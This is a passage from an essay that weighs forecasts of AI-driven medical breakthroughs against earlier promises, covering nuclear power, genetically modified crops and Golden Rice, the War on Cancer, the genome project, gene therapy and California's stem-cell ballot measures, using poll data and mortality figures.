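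Heart disease could have the same kind of test. For Alzheimer's disease, counting how many people develop it at each age would be better, because death certificates often leave it out. Mental illness would need a repeated survey with the same questions each time, since the number of diagnoses also depends on how many people seek help.

With a single threshold, the claim would be false if cancer deaths fell by 60%, even though that would be more progress against the disease than in any previous decade. Amodei could avoid this by giving a probability for each of several results, such as falls of 25%, 60% and 95%. People could then compare his record with other forecasters'.

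They also wouldn't need to wait until 2036 to start checking. Even with the fast trials that Amodei expects, treatments would have to be shown to work well before deaths fell by 95%. A fair milestone might be that, by the end of 2030, AI-designed treatments have extended patients' lives in phase 3 trials for each of the five cancers that kill the most Americans: lung, bowel, pancreatic, breast and prostate.

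## How promised benefits fared with nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Nobody can fully judge Amodei's forecast before the 2030s, but the promises made for nuclear power and genetically modified crops are old enough to judge now. Promoters led with each technology's promised benefits, including health benefits, but large parts of the public still came to oppose both.

### "Atoms for Peace" and "too cheap to meter"

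President Dwight Eisenhower made the case for peaceful uses of atomic energy at the United Nations on 8 December 1953 (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953). He began by telling delegates that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions and held many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He then proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, whose experts would apply it to farming, medicine and especially electricity. He said he wanted to hasten the day when "fear of the atom will begin to disappear" from people's minds.

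Eisenhower also asked who could doubt that atomic power would quickly become universal and economical if the world's scientists had enough nuclear material to work with. Altman's argument for ten gigawatts likewise treats a shortage of one input as the main obstacle. Engineers got enough uranium, but reactors remained expensive for other reasons. Unlike Altman, Eisenhower offered a form of international control along with the benefits. The resulting International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, still inspects nuclear sites.

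The medical part of the promise came true. Hospitals now use radioactive substances, many of them made in reactors, for tens of millions of scans and treatments a year.

Lewis Strauss went much further in a 1954 speech to science writers. He was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Strauss expected his listeners' children to have electricity "too cheap to meter," know of great famines only from history, travel fast and safely by sea and air, and live far longer "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, reproduces the passage.

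Some of these forecasts have come true. Flying is fast and very safe, and American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to nearly 80. Atomic science had little to do with either improvement. People remember only the forecast about electricity.

Supporters of nuclear power have long argued that Strauss was thinking of fusion, the joining of light atoms. The reactors that companies went on to build use fission, the splitting of heavy ones. Supporters say he could not mention fusion because the government's fusion programme was secret. His son, a biographer and some former staff agreed that he meant fusion.

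Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that he meant fusion. The speech and the notes his staff had prepared were about fission. A few days later, reporters asked Strauss on the radio about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he said that power too cheap to meter might be "close at hand". When he first spoke publicly about fusion, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss probably meant fission but was speaking only for himself. Strauss had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he would make some "as a person". Few people remember that qualification, and they may also forget that Amodei said "I think".

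Electricity companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of one in Cleveland called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, somebody would still have to pay for the power stations and wires. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion" that would make bills harder to explain.

### Opinion before and after the accidents

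In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published a study of how American television, news magazines, cartoonists and columnists had presented nuclear power since 1945. They called the early, dominant presentation the "progress package", which framed the issue "in terms of society's commitment to technological development and economic growth" (quoted in Del Pero, *We Are All Harrisburg*, 2015). It appealed to people across the political spectrum, and in 1962 even the radical Students for a Democratic Society hoped that nuclear energy would power smaller, more humane cities.

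By the late 1970s, other presentations of nuclear power competed with this one. One emphasised that companies and officials did not answer to the public, and another that the technology had escaped human control. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, these became the main ways of interpreting the accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Gamson and Modigliani thought that people draw on their own experience and existing beliefs as well as on what the media tell them, and this accident was easy to interpret in different ways. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* explains that some people were reassured because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

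Before the accident, most polls were favourable to nuclear power. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 poll in which 48% of Americans wanted more nuclear plants and 31% did not. In the Harris polls that Resources for the Future reviews, supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one in the mid-1970s and two to one in October 1978.

Supporters of new nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the last Harris poll before the accident and by one point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August. Opponents were briefly ahead in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters led again by 12 points. The accident seems to have weakened support considerably without making it collapse, reducing the lead by about half over nine months.

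People were much less willing to live near a reactor. Gallup asked about this before Three Mile Island, just after it, and two months after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. Gallup's more recent surveys, including those in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and Gallup (2026), used different wording, so the table shows only a rough trend.

| Year | Question | In favour | Against |
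|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A plant in your area | 42% | 45% |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | A plant in your area | 33% | 60% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | A plant in your area | 23% | 73% |
| 2001 | A plant in your area | 34% | 63% |
| 2026 | A plant in your area | 45% | 53% |
| 1994 | Using nuclear energy | 57% | 37% |
| 2016 | Using nuclear energy | 44% | 54% |
| 2025 | Using nuclear energy | 61% | 35% |

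(For 1976 to 1986, "in favour" means "not against".)

Researchers disagree about Chernobyl's effect on American opinion, and the sociologist Eugene Rosa has taken both sides. Rosa (2001) wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that Chernobyl hardened the public's ambivalence into opposition. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that he said the accident had little effect, and that opposition had grown in the early 1980s along with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Gallup's local question can't settle this, because its results have a seven-year gap between the two accidents.

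Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Rosa reports that in 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and only 26% favoured it. In an Associated Press poll the same year, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, 45% supported using nuclear energy and about a third opposed it. Many people evidently accepted existing reactors but did not want new ones.

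Support for nuclear power has recovered strongly in recent years. According to Pew Research Center, 69% of Republicans now favour expanding it, as do 52% of Democrats, up 15 points among Democrats since 2020. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. Most people still did not want a plant in their own area.

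### Whether broken promises turned people against reactors

Disappointment over the price of electricity probably explains little of the fall in support for nuclear power. Only a handful of commercial plants were running in the early 1960s, and electricity had not become free, yet Americans still supported nuclear power by about three to one in the mid-1970s. If the failure of Strauss's forecast had turned people against the industry, support should have fallen much earlier.

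The industry's troubles also began before the public turned against it. Del Pero reports that American electricity companies ordered 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, but only 11 between 1975 and 1978. In 1975 alone they put off 122 of the 191 plants they had under construction and cancelled another nine. Building costs had risen, stricter rules had slowed construction, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the companies had expected. In those years the Harris polls still showed a large national majority in favour of nuclear power.

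Local opinion mattered as well as national opinion. Local opponents used new environmental laws to delay plants, which added to their cost. In October 1978, Americans still favoured new plants by two to one, but opposed having one in their own community by 56% to 35%. A promise to cure cancer may likewise not win over the neighbours of a data centre, because people can support a technology in general and still stop a particular project.

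Promises about safety are a more plausible cause. A 1974 study for the regulator compared the risk of a reactor accident with that of a meteorite strike. Five years later a reactor melted down, and the company that ran it tried to play down the accident. Polls reviewed by Resources for the Future consistently found that most people thought the company had hidden the danger. Yet the share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only two points higher than before the accident. So support may have fallen more because people lost trust in those running the plants than because they thought the risk was higher than they had believed, though the polls can't prove it.

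People had reasons for distrust even before the accident. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it, until Congress replaced it with separate agencies in 1974. Private insurers had also refused to cover the full risk of an accident, which made it hard to believe that one was almost impossible. Congress then capped the nuclear companies' liability at $560 million.

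For *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1988), Levi and Holder surveyed 289 students at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters knew roughly as much about nuclear power as opponents did, but had more trust in what the government and industry told them. This counts against the idea that opponents merely needed more information. It doesn't show that distrust caused their opposition, since people who dislike a technology may also come to distrust those who promote it.

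Some of the fear of nuclear power had little to do with its promised benefits. In a 1978 study described in the National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023), 76 people rated the risks of various technologies. They saw nuclear power as uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, and thought its benefits were very low. In a later experiment, 1,226 Americans designed a low-carbon electricity supply for 2050. All of them saw facts about each energy source's performance, emissions and risks, but only some saw the sources' names. The word "nuclear" put people off even when they had the facts, as those who saw the names got 19% of their electricity from nuclear power, compared with about 26% for those who did not.

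Rosa blames accidents, distrust of institutions and the industry's false assurances about safety, cost and waste. These causes are hard to separate. An accident does more damage to a company that has said accidents can't happen, and people who have caught a company in one false claim are less likely to believe its account of an accident. The National Academies advise the industry not to call its new reactors "walkaway safe", because a single accident could destroy trust for a long time.

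Messages can still help if they answer the question people are asking. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a pollster that has worked for the nuclear industry, describes which messages worked in the United States after Chernobyl. Hearing that Americans had invented the technology did not reassure people, and they dismissed President Reagan's praise of its safety record as political. The industry had more success explaining that the Soviet reactor had lacked the strong containment building that American plants have. That is the industry's own judgement of its campaign, but it makes sense, because the difference between the reactors was specific and people could check it.

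Support for nuclear power has recovered recently even though the old promise of cheap electricity has still not been kept. The historian Spencer Weart, quoted in Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited*, thinks that fear of reactors had been declining since 1986, partly because the end of the Cold War reduced the fear of nuclear war. Gallup suggests that support falls when oil and gas are cheap and rises when people worry about energy prices, but this is an educated guess because it didn't ask people for their reasons. If it is right, benefits influence opinion mainly when people feel a need for them in their own lives.

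### Monsanto's advertisements

Genetically modified crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Most were soybeans that survived a weedkiller, or maize and cotton that resisted insects. These crops saved farmers time or money but had almost no benefits that shoppers could notice.

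In June 1998 Monsanto, the American company that sold both the soybeans and the weedkiller, began an advertising campaign in Europe, spending about £1 million in Britain. One advertisement said that worrying about starving future generations would not feed them, but food biotechnology would. Others gave the contact details of critics such as Greenpeace and invited readers to hear all sides. The campaign went badly, even though it was more open than most corporate advertising.

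That autumn Greenpeace obtained a confidential report that the American pollster Stan Greenberg had written for Monsanto. He described an "ongoing collapse of public support" for biotechnology and modified food in Britain. About half the public viewed modified food negatively, up from fewer than four in ten a year earlier. Greenberg wrote that support kept falling even though he had repeatedly expected it to stop.

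The polling shows that the campaign did not stop the decline, but not that it made matters worse. Opinion was already getting more negative before the advertisements appeared. The same summer, Prince Charles attacked modified crops in a newspaper article, and the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats. Britons also remembered that their government had assured them for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Without a comparison group that had not seen the advertisements, nobody can separate their effect from these other influences.

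In 1999 Britain's advertising regulator upheld several complaints that Monsanto's advertising claims were misleading. Later that year its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that Monsanto had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded, and that its enthusiasm had come across as arrogance.

Tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes had done better. Two British supermarkets sold it from 1996, clearly labelled as modified and in larger tins than ordinary purée for the same price. Shoppers bought about 1.8 million tins before the wider controversy led the shops to withdraw it in 1999. They seem to have been willing to buy modified food for a small benefit they could see, at least until the argument over the whole technology affected the purée too. Feeding the world was a far bigger benefit, but the products on sale did not obviously provide it.

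### Golden Rice

The industry needed a modified crop that would plainly help poor people, and in January 2000 it seemed to have one. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. It is called Golden Rice because the beta-carotene makes the grains yellow. According to the World Health Organization, a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

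*Time* magazine put Potrykus on its cover with the words "This rice could save a million kids a year," and biotechnology companies featured the rice in their advertising. According to Greenpeace, Syngenta, which held commercial rights to the rice, said that a one-month delay would make 50,000 children go blind. This is a clear example of arguing that delay causes harm, but the figure was too high. It amounts to 600,000 children a year, more than the World Health Organization's highest estimate of how many go blind from vitamin A deficiency, and the rice was still years from being ready to plant.

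The first version also contained very little beta-carotene, about 1.6 micrograms in each gram of rice. A child of two needs about 300 micrograms of vitamin A a day. On the usual assumption that the body needs 12 micrograms of beta-carotene to make one of vitamin A, the child would have to eat

300 × 12 ÷ 1.6 = 2,250 grams

of uncooked rice a day. A later study found that adults converted the beta-carotene in Golden Rice about three times as efficiently as this, which would cut the amount to some 700 grams, still far more than a small child can eat. The developers replied, reasonably, that the rice only had to add to the vitamin A that children got from other food. But even Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had helped to fund the research, wrote in 2001 that the public relations uses of Golden Rice had "gone too far".

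In 2005 Syngenta's researchers reported a version of the rice with up to 37 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, 23 times as much as the original. The rice that breeders eventually grew in fields had less. The International Rice Research Institute, which led the later development, expected it to meet 30–50% of a young child's average requirement for vitamin A.

Turning it into a good crop took much longer. In 2014 the institute said its leading version yielded less than ordinary rice, and it switched to another. Opponents had destroyed one of its test fields in the Philippines in 2013. The researchers also damaged their own cause with a 2012 study, which showed that Chinese children could get plenty of vitamin A from the rice. The journal retracted it in 2015 because the team could not show that it had followed the rules on ethical approval and consent.

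In 2017 and 2018, regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted Golden Rice as safe to eat. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, and farmers there harvested about 100 tonnes in 2022. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by Greenpeace, a farmers' group and others. The judges said scientists disagreed about the rice's safety, and they ordered planting to stop until the government could show it had met the legal requirements. The ban still stood in 2025, a quarter of a century after the *Time* cover, and no country was growing Golden Rice on a large scale.

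Many scientists blame the opponents for the delay. In a 2016 letter, more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to end its campaign and asked how many poor people must die before the world called this a crime against humanity. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life to a decade of delay. Strict rules for modified crops made every step slower and more expensive than for a conventionally bred rice.

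The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that Golden Rice was late mainly because it wasn't ready. They have a good case for the years before 2016. Wesseler and Zilberman treated the rice as available from the early 2000s, when the existing version had too little beta-carotene and nobody had bred it into varieties that farmers wanted. But after about 2018, opponents deserve much more of the blame for the delay. Regulators in several countries had found the rice safe, and in the Philippines a court case stopped farmers who were already growing it.

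How much good Golden Rice would have done is also uncertain. Researchers have measured how well people absorb vitamin A from the rice, but no published trial has tested whether eating it prevents blindness or death. Meanwhile, the Philippine government gave children vitamin A capsules and encouraged manufacturers to add the vitamin to food, and the share of young children with a deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008. Many of the children in the early slogans would have got their vitamin A without Golden Rice, though the rice could still help children who didn't get the capsules.

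### Accepting the medicine and refusing the food

Europeans did not reject genetic modification as such. The best evidence comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey of public opinion. In 1996 its interviewers asked about 16,000 people in the European Union about six uses of biotechnology:

- testing people for inherited diseases
- putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin
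- making crops resistant to insects
- modifying food, for instance to keep it fresh for longer
- modifying animals for medical research
- modifying animals such as pigs so that surgeons could transplant their organs into people

Eurobarometer asked people whether they thought each use of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether society should encourage it. George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, led the analysis. People strongly supported genetic testing and medicines. Modified food had much less support, and many people thought it was both risky and not very useful. When Eurobarometer repeated the survey in 1999, after the arguments over Monsanto, support for modified food had fallen sharply, but people still favoured the medical uses.

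Respondents rarely supported a use they did not think was useful, and they often accepted some risk from uses they did think were useful. But people who thought a use was morally wrong tended to oppose it even if they also thought it was useful. A medical purpose was therefore not always enough to win support. In 1996, many people found transplanting organs from modified pigs morally unacceptable and did not want to encourage it, even though it could save lives.

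The split was still there in the 2010 survey, in which 61% of Europeans disagreed that society should encourage modified food and only 23% agreed. More than 60% approved of gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's own genes. The questions were not identical, since people could approve of gene therapy on the condition that strict laws controlled it. Some might have accepted modified food on the same condition, but the difference in wording is unlikely to account for a gap of about 40 points.

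These results partly support the case for talking about benefits, because Europeans did care whether a technology was useful. But they judged each use separately, and approving of insulin from modified bacteria, which diabetics had been injecting since the 1980s, did not make them want modified soya. Views of radiation also depended on its use. The people who rated nuclear power so badly in the 1978 study were much less worried about medical X-rays.

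Opinion on AI shows a similar split, but people may find it harder to act on. A European could take the insulin and not buy the modified food, whereas a general-purpose model comes with all its uses at once. A company might hope that people will accept the whole model for its medical uses, but they could equally ask for narrow medical AI.

### The trouble with choosing famous failures

Nuclear power and modified crops are well known for meeting strong opposition, so we can't use them to estimate how often promises of benefits fail. Promoters of air travel and personal computers also made extravagant claims, and the public embraced both. A fair estimate would need a list of technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a measure of how boldly people promoted each one. Medicine offers more cases, including some where the promised cures arrived.

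Similar promises about the same technology had very different results from one country to another. The promises about nuclear power were much the same in France and the United States, but after the 1973 oil crisis France built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity. Americans have eaten food made from modified maize and soya for decades, while European shops mostly avoid it. These differences suggest that local conditions, such as a country's need for energy, how far people trust their regulators and how much say they have over new projects, often matter more than the promise. They don't prove it, because France and the United States differ in many other ways too.

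The historical record also can't isolate the effect of a message. Monsanto's advertisements ran during a food scare, and the promises about nuclear power came at a time when people feared nuclear war. To measure how hearing about a benefit changes people's opinions, researchers have to choose at random who hears about it.

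## How earlier promises of cures fared, from the War on Cancer to mRNA vaccines

Promises to cure disease resemble Amodei's forecast more closely than promises about nuclear power or genetically modified crops do. American presidents, scientists and companies have predicted the defeat of cancer since about 1970. They missed their deadlines, sometimes badly, yet the public mostly kept supporting the research. By contrast, scientists delivered COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and Americans' trust in science then fell.

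### What a promise does before it comes true

Some sociologists study the effects a promise about technology has before its outcome is known, such as who funds the project or joins it because of the promise. They don't try to judge whether the promise will come true. They call this the sociology of expectations. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, describe expectations as guiding research, attracting interest and bringing in investment.

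Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher in this field, compares a promise to an unspoken contract. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes him as writing that promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Once funders and colleagues accept a promise, the person who made it has to deliver something close to it, or at least appear to be making progress.

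Brown and Michael also use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that confidence in a technology depends on how close people are to the work. Those who do the experiments have doubts because they see what goes wrong. Opponents and competitors have doubts for other reasons. The people in between, who use or pay for the technology but don't work on it, are the most confident. MacKenzie calls this dip in doubt the "certainty trough".

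Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans. One researcher recalled heart surgeons in the early 1990s talking as if people would routinely get a pig's heart at 50. By the time of the interviews, nearly everyone thought those hopes naive, but they disagreed about stem cells, the next big hope. A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles, while a laboratory researcher predicted stem cells would hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the pressure to exaggerate on the need for money.

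These interviews illustrate the theory but do little to prove it, because Brown and Michael quote only a handful of people and asked them to remember what they had believed ten years earlier. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some scientists make bold promises themselves. Brown and Michael reply that the same person can be cautious in the laboratory and confident when raising money. That is often true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since its supporters can say that any confident scientist is raising money.

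Their point about incentives is easier to check. Entrepreneurs gain early, while hopes raise the share price, and later disappointment mostly hurts investors, patients and governments.

### The War on Cancer

In December 1969, campaigners for cancer research ran full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." They proposed 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence, as the target, and Congress passed a resolution in 1970 naming the same year. In January 1971, President Richard Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which expanded the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds much of the country's cancer research. In *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon (1971) called the campaign a "great crusade"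 and a reason for "new hope", but gave no deadline.

Some of the people who designed the Act were less hopeful in private, including at least one who was not a laboratory scientist. Benno Schmidt, a financier, chaired the panel that advised Congress. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible*, he and his colleagues knew that good treatments were unlikely without long-term research into basic biology, though the public rhetoric suggested otherwise.

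The CDC's statistical report *Health, United States, 2016* gives death rates adjusted for the ageing of the population.

| Year | Cancer deaths per 100,000 Americans |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 198.6 |
| 1980 | 207.9 |
| 1990 | 216.0 |
| 2000 | 199.6 |
| 2015 | 158.5 |

By 1976 nobody had conquered cancer, and the death rate was still rising. In 2000 it was almost the same as in 1970. Some cancers became curable in those years, particularly testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia, but these are rare, so the cures had little effect on the overall death rate. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) found that by 2006 the rate was 11% below its 1970 level for men and 6% below for women. It also noted that people cited the trends as evidence of both progress and failure.

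The larger gains came later. The American Cancer Society's *A Half Century of Progress in 'War on Cancer'* (2021) puts the fall in the cancer death rate between 1971 and 2019 at 27%, and attributes it to prevention and early detection as well as treatment. Much of the fall in lung cancer deaths came from people smoking less, partly because of taxes and smoke-free laws. Deaths from pancreatic cancer became more common. According to the American Cancer Society (2026), the decline since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths. That figure compares actual deaths with the number expected if the rate had stayed at its peak, so it doesn't show how many lives the Act saved.

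Congress did not punish the NCI for missing the 1976 date. The agency's yearly budget grew from $227 million in 1971 to about $6 billion half a century later, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. Budgets are only an indirect measure of public support, but a programme that voters resented is unlikely to have grown so much under both parties. Voters also had to give up very little apart from money, since cancer research did not threaten anyone's job or require a large building at the edge of town.

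### Ending death from cancer by 2015

In early 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In an interview for Miller's article *2015* (2003), he said this meant eliminating some cancers and controlling the rest, so that people lived with them as they do with diabetes, rather than "curing" cancer. He doubted that anyone could get rid of the disease altogether by then.

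Von Eschenbach argued that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially. He compared it to a penny that doubles every day, which is worth only $82 after two weeks but more than $5 million after 30 days. His evidence included the number of published papers on cancer, which had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million 32 years later, doubling about every nine years. At that pace, the number would double little more than once before 2015. Javorsky cites the same kind of growth to argue that publishing many more papers does not produce cures.

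Members of the NCI's advisory board questioned the goal within months. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) reports that von Eschenbach told them it was not "an unrealistic expectation". In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked what it would take to reach the goal by 2010. In *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, von Eschenbach estimated that an extra $4.2 billion over five years would speed progress, though perhaps not enough to meet that date. Congress instead kept the NCI's budget roughly flat for most of the next decade.

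In 2015 cancer killed 595,930 Americans, according to the CDC's *Mortality in the United States, 2015*. That was more than the 570,280 deaths von Eschenbach had expected for 2005, because the population had grown and aged. The age-adjusted rate had fallen by 21% since 2000, or about 1.5% a year, which was good progress but far less than he had promised.

*Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), a repost of an interview with MedPage Today, reports that von Eschenbach called the statement the biggest mistake of his life. He still thought the idea was right and blamed the way he had presented it. The statement did his career little harm, since he went on to run the FDA.

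The missed deadline did not deter politicians either. President Barack Obama announced a "Cancer Moonshot" in January 2016, days after the deadline passed. That December Congress authorised $1.8 billion for it over seven years, as part of a larger medical bill that passed by 392 votes to 26 in the House and 94 to 5 in the Senate. President Joe Biden relaunched the programme in 2022 to cut the cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years. People will be able to check progress against this target, which requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, somewhat faster than the recent trend of 2%.

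### The genome and the constellation of stars

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced that scientists had completed a first survey of the human genome, the full set of human DNA. He predicted that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". He said it was now conceivable that his audience's grandchildren would "know the term cancer only as a constellation of stars" (The White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000).

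Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the publicly funded project, saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". He ran one of the two laboratories that had read the genome, so he knew the work firsthand, but he was also president of a company with shareholders.

Clinton also made a more specific promise, that scientists would finish a nearly error-free version of the human genome sequence before the 50th anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix, less than three years away. They announced it in April 2003, days before the anniversary. This was an engineering goal with a deadline, and the researchers already knew how to reach it.

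The medical results took much longer. Francis Collins, who led the public project, had predicted in 2000 that genetic diagnosis would arrive within ten years and that treatments would begin to follow about five years later. In 2010 the *New York Times* reported that the project had produced few cures. It described a study of 19,000 women in which 101 genetic variants linked to heart disease did not help predict who would develop it, and asking about family medical history worked better.

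Doctors have since made more use of the genome. They often sequence tumours to choose a drug. Studies of families with unusual genes also led to a powerful class of cholesterol drugs, which the FDA first approved in 2015. But Alzheimer's and Parkinson's still have no cure. Venter said in 2000 that about 2,000 Americans died of cancer each day, when the true figure was about 1,500. *Cancer statistics, 2026* projects 626,140 US cancer deaths for the year, or about 1,700 a day.

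Many Americans were uneasy even on the day of the announcement. Venter told the White House audience about a poll published that morning, in which 46% expected the project's impact to be negative. He worried that people would use genetic information to discriminate, and called for new laws and better scientific education. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating based on people's genes, with only one vote against in the House and none in the Senate.

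The cures were slow to arrive, but no large movement against genome research followed. Tens of millions of people paid companies to analyse their DNA, mostly out of curiosity about their ancestors. The new law may have calmed some fears, but people also had little direct experience of the harm they had worried about.

### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy had a much worse setback. American doctors first tried it on a child with an inherited immune disease in 1990, and enthusiasm spread quickly. In 1995 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health concluded that no trial had yet clearly shown a benefit. The panel blamed researchers and their sponsors for overselling the results.

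Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that stops the body from getting rid of ammonia, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. The trial tested safety and could not have cured him. Doctors injected him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and he died four days later, on 17 September, after a massive immune reaction.

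The FDA found that the researchers had treated Jesse Gelsinger even though his ammonia level exceeded the trial's limit. They had also not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys that had received similar viruses. The lead scientist, James Wilson, had founded a company with a stake in the technology. The FDA halted the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy trials, and investors became much more cautious.

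In 2000, a French team reported the field's first clear success: gene therapy had restored the immune systems of children who could not fight infections. But the inserted genes later caused leukaemia in five of the 20 children treated in Paris and London, and one of them died. Around this time, the laboratory researcher who doubted stem cells told Brown and Michael that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death".

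He was too pessimistic. Researchers developed safer viruses, and in 2017 the FDA approved the country's first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a rare form of blindness. In 2019 it approved another for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills babies. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia, where Gelsinger had died, treated a baby with a gene-editing drug they had designed for him alone. The baby had a disorder from the same group as Gelsinger's, and his condition improved. Work on pig organs has also revived, and since 2022 surgeons have put modified pig hearts and kidneys into a few living patients. People who see the obstacles up close can still underestimate how many their successors will overcome.

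Gene therapy took 27 years to go from its first American patient to its first American approval for an inherited disease. The new treatments are for small groups of patients, and some cost more than $2 million each.

Gelsinger's death drove away investors and brought stricter supervision, but most of the public seems to have stayed in favour of gene therapy throughout. In a 1986 survey for Congress, 83% of Americans approved of altering human cells to cure a usually fatal genetic disease. In 2018, 72% told Pew Research Center that it would be appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease. The second question concerned a more controversial procedure, so the lower figure does not show a decline in support.

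### California votes twice on stem cells

Voters rarely decide directly whether to fund a medical promise. Californians did so for stem cell research in 2004 and again in 2020, which makes theirs an unusually good case to study. Stem cells can develop into other types of cell, and scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for research on stem cells from human embryos in 2001, so Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led a campaign for the state to fund it.

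The campaign spent at least $25 million, many times what its opponents had. Its advertisements featured the actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, and Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident and died weeks before the vote. The measure's official name was the California Stem Cell Research and Cures Act. An economic study the campaign commissioned predicted the state would gain at least $6.4 billion from extra revenue and lower health costs over the life of the programme.

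| | Proposition 71, November 2004 | Proposition 14, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | $3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Estimated cost with interest | $6 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Vote in favour | 59% | 51% |
| Vote against | 41% | 49% |

By 2020 the state's stem-cell agency had paid for new laboratories and more than 60 clinical trials. It had supported research behind two approved cancer drugs, but no stem-cell treatment developed with its money had FDA approval for general use. The state had received less than $1 million in royalties. The clearest medical success was a treatment for children born without working immune systems. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected a faulty gene in the children's blood stem cells, and the treatment worked in nearly all of them. But the company that held the licence dropped the treatment because the disease is so rare.

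Voters gave the agency another $5.5 billion, but support fell by eight points. Disappointment may be one reason, as newspapers and other critics complained about the lack of cures. But Obama had lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009, so the need for state funding was less obvious. The pandemic had also damaged California's finances, and voters, who normally approve school bonds, had rejected a $15 billion one in March 2020. Under these conditions, the measure's passage is more surprising than its smaller majority.

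Support fell eight points after 16 years without the promised cures, which also bears on Amodei's diagnosis. Californians were paying for the research themselves and could see how little had reached patients, yet half of them were willing to pay again.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's attempt to improve cancer care with its Watson computer is the closest precedent for today's AI promises. Watson became famous in 2011 for beating two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon applied it to cancer. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted, quotes a salesperson who said Watson could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care.

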